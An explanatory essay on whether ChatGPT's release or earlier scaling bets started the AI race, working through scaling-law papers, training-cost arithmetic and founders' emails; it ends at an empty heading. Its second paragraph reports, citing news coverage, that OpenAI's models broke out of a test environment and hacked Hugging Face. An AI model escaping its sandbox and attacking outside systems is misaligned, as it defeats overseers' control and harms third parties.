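# Did early model releases start the AI race, or did bets on scaling?

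## The dispute, and what would settle it

Since about 2020 a handful of companies have spent fast-growing sums on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Observers disagree about what started this race. Some say it began when competitors hurried to match ChatGPT, which OpenAI, an American AI company, released on 30 November 2022. Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) quotes a description of that release as a "low-key research preview". Others say the race began several years earlier, when a few laboratories found that larger models perform better in a predictable way and decided to build them whatever their rivals released.

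The answer bears on whether one company can slow the industry by holding back. In 2026, two companies held back for safety reasons. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a second pause in September. On 30 November, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced that it would start training its next model six weeks late and had stopped releasing new frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time) to the general public, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such steps should slow rivals if releases are what drive them,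 but if each company follows its own plan to build larger models, a company that pauses may lose its lead and change little else.

### What a language model is, and what one costs

A language model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It uses a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training software feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction with the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. With enough text and repetition, the network learns to write, translate and do some arithmetic, though nobody programmed those skills. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, Perrigo describes such systems as grown rather than designed. To turn the network into a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good answers and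 on people's ratings.

Much of the money goes on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Dario Amodei, who helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, recalled in early 2025, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that his group first measured its trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000. He told Perrigo that Claude 3, released in March 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million. He expected about $1 billion for the frontier models then in training and about $10 billion for the next generation. These figures all come from one executive, and they are not directly comparable because the early ones are for small test models and the later ones for flagship products. Still, it was because of costs on this scale that frontier training had come to involve investors as well as researchers.

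Quoted training costs can also mislead. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have trained its model for under $6 million, Quartz (2025) reported, and the release of its R1 model in January 2025 wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market. Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, thought markets had concluded too early that DeepSeek had broken the link between scale and performance. Amodei replied at the CFR event that a few million dollars covered only the training run, and that DeepSeek, like its American rivals, had spent billions on the research around it.

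### The two claims

In an AI race, developers act faster or accept more risk because they expect rivals to get ahead. Companies that grow quickly for other reasons are not racing, even if they do so at the same time.

Quartz gives the popular form of the release claim, that ChatGPT "accidentally started an arms race". Google declared a "code red" and scrambled to release its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and China's technology giants rushed to build chatbots too. The order of these events doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the race, and the claim is stronger with a mechanism. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) offers one from economics. In a technological race, the first company gets the largest reward, so speed is worth more, and companies should be expected to invest less in responsible development than they would without a race. On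 the release view, more than one company had a capable model before ChatGPT and reasons not to release it, and each could wait as long as the others did. Once ChatGPT launched, a cautious company lost customers by waiting and protected nobody, since a similar product was already on the market.

Amodei acted on this theory. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back because, Perrigo reports, Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race. Amodei later conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which covers more than releases. But worry about who would control AI predates every launch in the dispute. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015, and STL.News' *History of ChatGPT* (2026) links that choice to concern about concentrated power.

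The claim that scaling bets started the race rests on what researchers believed before there was a product to copy. Amodei said at the CFR event that in 2019 and 2020 his group at OpenAI found that more computation and data improved models on all kinds of cognitive tasks, even with relatively simple algorithms. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such results that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. The group forecast that the trends would continue in models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Anyone who trusts such a forecast has a reason to spend even without a rival, and spending for that reason is a scaling bet. On this view, ChatGPT was a product of a bet already under way.

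Amodei recalled these forecasts after they had proved correct, and he is also a leading source for the opposing claim. He says many people inside and outside OpenAI did not share the belief at the time. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recall in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the dominant narrative in the technology world was that continued scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence and then superintelligence. A small group's bet could therefore explain how the spending began without explaining why so many others joined in.

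### What a rival learns from a release

"Release" means any way a developer makes a model known or usable to outsiders. The four common ways each give a competitor something different.

- From a research paper, a competitor learns that a result is possible and, if the paper is detailed, how to obtain it.
- With paid access, usually through an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the model, outsiders can check the claimed abilities for themselves. The method and the weights stay hidden.
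- A public product adds evidence of demand. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.
- With open weights, which anyone can download, a competitor gets the model itself and can run or modify it without paying for the training. It does not thereby learn how to train a larger one.

Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) traces how models like GPT-3 spread from OpenAI to other developers. Excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply when people using OpenAI's paid interface began posting demonstrations on Twitter, rather than when the paper came out. Rethink Priorities' summary of the project, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, says that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories had the engineers, data and computing power, but were held back because they did not appreciate how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. The news that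 scaling works may therefore help a rich competitor more than the weights would. For smaller groups, the main obstacle was computing power, and a GPT-3-like model became easier to obtain only in May 2022, when Meta opened access to the weights of its OPT-175B.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to generate deceptive or abusive text, according to the statement quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to leave time for risk analysis between them. Holding back weights makes misuse harder, but it does little to stop a well-funded laboratory from drawing its own conclusions about scale.

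### Four meanings of "the race"

People who say the race sped up may mean that more companies joined, more money came in, capabilities grew faster, or developers released models earlier and tested them less. A release could cause any one of these without the others.

Google had trained models in GPT-3's class before ChatGPT appeared; LaMDA-PT and PaLM are both on Cottier's list. Its hurried launch of Bard is therefore evidence that it released a model earlier than it otherwise would have. By itself, the launch doesn't show whether Google's models were improving faster than before.

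Amodei estimated at the CFR event that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, so new companies can also reach last year's level without the frontier advancing any faster. He had counted three to five companies able to build frontier models, all American, until DeepSeek joined them.

Investment is the easiest of the four to measure. Companies worldwide invested about $582 billion in AI in 2025, up from $252 billion the year before, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *ChatGPT a 4 ans* (Laurence, 2026). That total doesn't separate spending on larger training runs from spending on serving customers with existing models.

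Safety researchers usually use "race" to mean companies cutting safety testing to release sooner. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that respond to a rival's announcement with a quick release of their own and cut short planned safety evaluations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics to include the higher risk of unsafe and error-prone systems that comes from rapid development and deployment. Both passages describe how competition could make systems less safe, but neither measures how many weeks of testing any company dropped.

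### What each claim predicts

Both sides appeal to the same events.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI | STL.News |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes a smaller version | *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* |
| 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish their scaling-laws paper | Cottier (for OpenAI's 2020 papers on scale) |
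| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | Cottier |
| Summer 2022 | Anthropic withholds the first Claude | Perrigo |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Semafor |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Narayanan and colleagues |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Martens |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Fortune |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | The Tribune |
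| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a six-week training delay and a pause in general releases | Scripps News |

The release claim predicts a change of trend after a release. The scaling claim predicts steady growth that began earlier. Let C(t) be the training compute of the largest model at time t. If it grows by a constant factor each year, then log C(t) = a + bt, a straight line with slope b. Now let T be the date of a release and add a term for any change in slope after it:

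log C(t) = a + bt + d × max(0, t − T)

If early releases started the race, d should be clearly positive at the end of 2022. If bets on scaling started it, d should be close to zero, and the line should already have been climbing in 2019 or 2020. The same test works for investment or the number of companies. At the CFR event, Amodei said spending on smarter models was growing something like tenfold a year, so for the release claim to hold for investment, spending must have grown more slowly before ChatGPT.

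A bend in the trend line would not prove that early releases started the race, because a bet on scaling can bend it too. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than the field would have expected (with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months), and he thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI was willing to pay for more compute than others. In recent years, AI that speeds up AI research could also have bent the line. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI.

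A straight line would not refute the release claim either. Spending can keep growing exponentially only if someone keeps funding it, and Perrigo noted in 2024 that investment could dry up if the next models disappointed. Without ChatGPT's success, growth might have flattened in 2023.

### One history, no control group

Settling the dispute requires knowing the counterfactual effect of a given decision, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. We can observe only what happened. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The researchers could observe many small races this way, but the real industry's race has happened only once.

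The effect of ChatGPT's release should be judged against what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Another company might have released a chatbot first. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei saying on a 2026 podcast that when he held Claude back, "probably the world gained a few months". So ChatGPT could have started the race and yet brought it forward by only months. How many months is hard to say. NDTV notes that Claude went public in March 2023, but Amodei says Anthropic released it because the race had already begun, so that date doesn't show what Anthropic would have done otherwise.

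The two claims can also both be true of a single company. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". So DeepMind made a research choice to scale, and a rival's model sped up the work. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 brought this work forward by six months at DeepMind and Google, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell whether insider knowledge, the paper or the later excitement had caused the speedup. Responsibility can't be divided into fixed shares when causes work together like this. OpenAI would have had no GPT-3 to publish if it hadn't bet on scaling, and other laboratories would have had less reason to copy that bet if it hadn't published.

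The timing of releases is also hard to use as evidence. Word of unreleased work travels between laboratories, and Cottier points to a news article that seems to describe DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or an early form of it, 11 months before the announcement. A rival that reacted to a rumour would appear in the data to have moved first. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, too close for yearly figures to separate their effects.

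Dated internal documents would help settle the dispute more than any trend line. A budget approved before November 2022 that already paid for the training runs of 2023 and 2024 would strongly support the scaling claim. A budget that a board raised in the weeks after ChatGPT, citing it as the reason, would support the release claim just as strongly. The release claim would also gain support if the companies with the most to lose from a chatbot, such as Google with its search business, changed course more than the rest. The pauses of 2026 are the closest thing to a reverse test, because a rival that was only reacting to the leader should slow down when the leader stops. But the pauses lasted between 11 days and six weeks, and a company that plans its training runs months ahead may not have had time to respond.

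## What the scaling experiments showed

Researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind published the main scaling experiments in 2017, 2020 and 2022. Each group trained many small models, fitted a curve to the models' errors and used it to predict how well a larger model would perform. All three papers came out before ChatGPT, so its success could not have influenced them, as it could have influenced executives' recollections years later.

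### Baidu's learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how a model's error falls as its training data grows. They studied machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field, they divided a large dataset into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, and looked for the model size that did best on each portion. The work took roughly 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks.

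In all four fields the errors followed a power law:

ε(m) = α × m^β

Here ε is the error on examples the model has not seen, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is a straight line, which anyone can extend to larger datasets. The exponent β was about −0.31 for classifying images, −0.30 for speech, −0.13 for translation and −0.07 for language models that predict whole words. So ten times the data would halve the share of images a model gets wrong but cut a language model's error by only about 14%.

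A better network design lowered the line without making it steeper. For example, two quite different designs for word models had almost the same exponent. Hestness and colleagues therefore presented more data and computing power as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they thought depended too often on "unreliable epiphany". They also proposed using the curves to estimate how much data and computation a given accuracy would require, which is already the reasoning behind a bet on scaling.

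But their results gave little reason to make that bet on language. Language models had the flattest curves of all, and the team concluded that they would need far more data to improve much. The largest experiments also ran out of GPU memory. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) also points out that studies like Baidu's had shown that a power law exists but gave no way to predict a particular model's performance.

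### OpenAI's law for computing power

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also studied the effect of computing power. They trained models that used the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, and ranged in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The training text was 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

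The scaling experiments measured error by the loss. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The test loss is the average loss per token on text the model did not train on. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

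For a developer who divides the computing power well between model size and data, they found:

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

L is the test loss, C is the training compute, and C_c is a fitted constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

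The loss fell slowly but very steadily as compute increased. This relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, from toy models to the largest the team trained. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Managers could therefore predict how ten times the computing power would affect the loss, even if they couldn't predict which research ideas would work.

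Amodei co-wrote the paper and is credited with guidance throughout the project. It dates from January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and concludes that larger models will probably keep getting better, which confirms part of what he told the CFR audience in 2025 about his group's beliefs at the time. But he and his co-authors were more guarded in print. They had no theory to explain the law and wrote that without one it was hard to know when to trust it. They also showed that the law must fail somewhere, because two of their equations contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.) GPT-3 used about 3,600, so on their central estimate the law might break down by about three times GPT-3's compute.

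OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first large test of the scaling trend. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that the trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

### DeepMind's correction

A company with a fixed budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised, wrongly as it turned out, that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice the data. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote.

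Training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, which makes six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

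Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked at the division of the budget again at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data. For GPT-3, the size penalty is 0.06 and the data penalty is 0.25, so a shortage of text raised its loss far more than a shortage of parameters did.

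Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute between model size and training data in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives their rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula, C = 6ND, gives C = 120N². For GPT-3's compute budget of 3.15 × 10^23 operations, N is therefore √(3.15 × 10^23 / 120), or about 51 billion parameters.

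| | GPT-3 | Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | about 51 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 1.02 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Size penalty | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Data penalty | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.96 |

Even an improvement of 0.04 corresponds to a large saving in compute. By the same formula, a developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% of its compute. These figures are only illustrative, because DeepMind fitted the formula to its own training text, not OpenAI's. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained with around 4 × 10^24 operations, about 13 times as many as GPT-3 used.

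The two teams disagreed largely because of how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled their training runs. Developers make big adjustments to a model's weights early in a run and smaller ones towards the end, on a schedule they set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models and took results partway through, when the adjustments were still large. The loss at that point was higher than it would have been in a run scheduled to end there. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made smaller amounts of data look less effective than they were, and contributed to the conclusion that developers should use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Many of the models in the OpenAI runs were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

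DeepMind then tested its answer by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute it had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

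The team acknowledged that this is only one comparison at full scale. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that rebuilt part of the data, questions the confidence intervals around the fitted formula. They do look too narrow. The formula's interval for the rate at which model size should grow with compute is 0.454 to 0.455, while another of DeepMind's methods gives 0.462 to 0.534. The practical rule has held up better than the exact constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the rule is still a sound guide.

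Other laboratories seem to have copied OpenAI's mistake along with its method. Four of the five large models that the DeepMind paper lists from before Chinchilla had trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, although the largest of the four was three times the size of the smallest. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the similar token counts to developers following Kaplan's advice and GPT-3's setup. They also wrote of "the race to train larger and larger models" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. About a week later, a forum post, *is the scaling race finally on*, discussed what the new laws meant for a race between big technology companies. Neither use of the word "race" proves that companies were spending out of fear of each other, but observers already saw a contest over size before ChatGPT.

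### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

A company can train a very large model only once or twice, so it cannot find good settings by trial and error at full size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used small runs instead. It trained a series of models by the same methods as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where a, b and c are fitted constants and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without looking at any partial results from it, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss on its own internal computer code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very close.

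If cost rises in proportion to compute, a run with a ten-thousandth of the compute of a $100 million run costs $10,000. Amodei's group made forecasts from small test models around 2020, extrapolating across a similar gap in compute. Someone who trusted the method could test a very large investment by making a very small one first. Outsiders have to take the result largely on trust, because OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety.

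OpenAI also tried to predict a measure closer to usefulness, the share of short Python programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On another task, called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did much better.

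### Why a lower loss does not guarantee a more useful model

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in a language model's loss could hide qualitative changes in what the model can do. They compared it to the economy, whose smooth overall growth doesn't show which technologies are about to appear.

Part of the difficulty is that modest gains on each step of a task compound. If a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 35%. To a customer, that may be the difference between a useless product and a useful one.

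Multiple-choice exams can mislead in a different way. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem to the probability that a model gives to the wrong answers. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right text, while the exam score depends on whether the right answer gets a higher probability than a few particular wrong ones. Those wrong answers can also become more likely as the model improves.

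How common such surprises are depends partly on what counts as a fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives a somewhat more hopeful picture, citing work showing that loss does track capability when the developer keeps the training data the same, even if the model's size and design change. If so, a laboratory comparing its own models can learn more from the loss than an outsider comparing rival companies' models.

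Developers could still expect bigger models to be better on the whole. But they could not use a scaling law to predict whether a model with a loss of 1.96 would sell, or to whom. They could learn some of that only by letting people use a model.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The laws above cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2023 that stage accounted for most of a model's performance on exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after it was trained further on people's ratings of its answers.

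Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 now use computing power in two further ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to good answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so no person has to rate them. The second is letting the finished model write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more computing power on every question.

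Gains from reinforcement learning follow a different curve from those of pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 problems held back from training. As compute grows, this pass rate rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the curve as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

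R is the pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the middle of the curve is. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 1, solves 40% of the problems at C_mid and about 56% with ten times as much compute. A further tenfold increase adds only about three percentage points.

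Other researchers fit a straight line with no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that both formulas fit the data it examines almost perfectly. This makes it hard to decide how much to spend, because gains continue steadily under one formula and level off under the other. Predictions were highly reliable in mathematics only up to about twice the compute already used, and they varied more in coding and planning. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss had extrapolated across a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The two cases are not strictly comparable, since a pass rate is a noisier measure than a loss, but on the public evidence, returns on the newer kind of scaling are much harder to predict than returns on pretraining were.

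It is unclear how much of the progress of 2025 and 2026 came from reinforcement learning and how much from better pretraining. These experiments measure the gain from adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, and a stronger pretrained model may well gain more.

Longer reasoning increases the computation needed each time a model is used, which changes who pays for scale and when. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from a model of GPT-3's size takes about 3.5 × 10^15 operations. The 51-billion-parameter alternative would need about 1 × 10^15. Hoffmann's rule leaves out this computation because it minimises the loss for a given training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, some developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

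Pretraining a model costs the same however many people use it, but the cost of reasoning rises with every question they ask. A company could make the scaling bet of 2020 without any customers, but much of today's spending on computation exists because companies released products and people used them.

### What Baidu did with its own result

A scaling law lets a company estimate what its money will buy, but the company still has to want the result, have the money and be willing to risk it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), published nine months before ChatGPT, gives two reasons why many institutions had begun building large models. Scaling laws made the results predictable, and the models could be built into products that earn money, such as search engines. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops large models, and Amodei co-wrote it, so it is an insider's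 account and not independent evidence. Insiders were already giving this explanation before ChatGPT, which counts in favour of the scaling claim, but scaling laws were only one of their two reasons.

Baidu is the best evidence that knowing the scaling law was not enough to take the lead. By the end of 2017 it had published an early version of the law and suggested that companies use it to plan their spending. It also had a search engine to improve. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues included no Baidu model in their 2022 list of some of the largest language models. The list is a selection, so it cannot show exactly where Baidu stood, but the company was not leading.

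Secret knowledge at OpenAI is unlikely to explain this. Kaplan and colleagues cited Baidu's paper as among the closest work to their own. Amodei was first author of a 2016 speech recognition paper, written with a member of the later Baidu team, in which errors fell along the same kind of curve. By 2020 OpenAI did have better tools, including a scaling law for computing power and a network design that made better use of long passages of text, but its language models still improved slowly with scale, as Baidu's had. Baidu's researchers concluded from the flat curve that language models would need far more data. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar curve as a reason to build a much larger model.

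## Why laboratories chose to scale, in their own documents

OpenAI's leaders were asking for far more computing power in 2017, more than two years before its researchers published their scaling laws. Some of their emails from that time became public when Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company, and OpenAI released others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, and its compiler reports checking each one against the originals. The founders wrote these emails while still arguing over money and hardware.

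### How Sutskever came to want bigger experiments

In February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk told his co-founders he was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts". Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who became OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems, and that nobody could build human-level AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He wrote that large computer clusters were "very worth getting" but mattered less than the people who have the ideas.

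By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Until shortly before then, a laboratory with more computers could run more experiments side by side but could not run a large experiment any faster, so universities could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to combine hundreds of GPUs on a single experiment. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger than before, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

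He gave a fuller argument in July. Breakthroughs in AI, he wrote, had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of it and stop improving it, and if it takes less time, they try a bigger model. He argued that hardware speed therefore limits what researchers can discover, just as a small particle accelerator limits physicists however clever they are. He still thought several important ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to experiment.

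Sutskever held this belief about research before Baidu published its learning curves. He wanted to scale up experiments with the video game Dota 2 and with a robot hand that was learning to solve a Rubik's Cube, and was not yet betting on language models. He relied on the history of the field and on optimism about new chips, without a fitted curve to extrapolate. Some of his forecasts were badly wrong. For example, he expected robotics to be completely solved within three years.

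Other companies' publications had helped persuade him. He pointed out that Google had used about 100 times the usual computation to improve the design of an image classifier, and that Facebook had published a way to train an image model on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. The claim that early releases started the race is mostly about ChatGPT, but these two rivals' papers were strengthening the case for scale inside OpenAI five years before ChatGPT came out.

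### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei traces his own belief to the same period. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from 2026, he recalled writing a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its argument was that clever new techniques matter very little. He listed seven things that do matter:

- the amount of computation
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
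- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working as the model grows
- two technical conditions, to do with normalization and conditioning, that keep the arithmetic stable in a very large network

Like Sutskever, he was thinking about games and robots as well as text.

He is vague about when he wrote the document. He says he has held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. A difference of a year doesn't matter to a dispute about 2022, but a dated copy would be better evidence than his memory, particularly since he now runs a company whose reputation rests partly on having anticipated scaling.

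For the same reason, what he told Patel about his doubts is more convincing. When he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the trend would continue to very powerful systems. Someone trying to make himself look good would more likely remember being sure. Even odds can justify a large bet. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and would be worth $100 million if the trend held. On average it is worth $50 million, five times its cost. But there is an even chance of losing the whole $10 million, so a cautious company could reasonably decline on the same evidence.

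### Google as the rival from the start

OpenAI's rivalry with Google began before OpenAI had a name. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, whom OpenAI's leaders constantly feared, according to The Verge (2026).

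Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in spring 2026, and the trial revealed more emails of this kind. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Musk suggested in November 2015 naming the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". The same month he insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

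At first OpenAI and DeepMind competed mainly for people. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. Brockman, another co-founder, later reported that OpenAI had raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 the next day and asked them to ignore all counteroffers. When Brockman worried in February 2016 about what to pay new recruits, Musk told him to offer more. Musk wrote that they would either hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

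That was already a race in the sense used here, because OpenAI's founders were hurrying in the expectation that DeepMind would get ahead. It began more than two years before GPT-1. Altman named no product or paper that had prompted his first email, and he was worried about who would own the technology. ChatGPT therefore can't have started the rivalry between these two laboratories, although a contest for a few dozen researchers is much smaller than the spending of 2023 and after.

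The founders also discussed whether publishing would help their rivals. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make it more dangerous. Sutskever agreed that sharing everything could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware build an unsafe system. He thought openness helped OpenAI recruit for now, and that it could stop sharing its science later.

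Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, put the problem more sharply in January 2018. He told Musk that a laboratory that publishes its research but can't compete with Google may be helping Google "for free", because Google can copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. So nearly five years before ChatGPT, someone close to OpenAI was describing how its publications could speed up a richer competitor.

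### How the bill grew to billions

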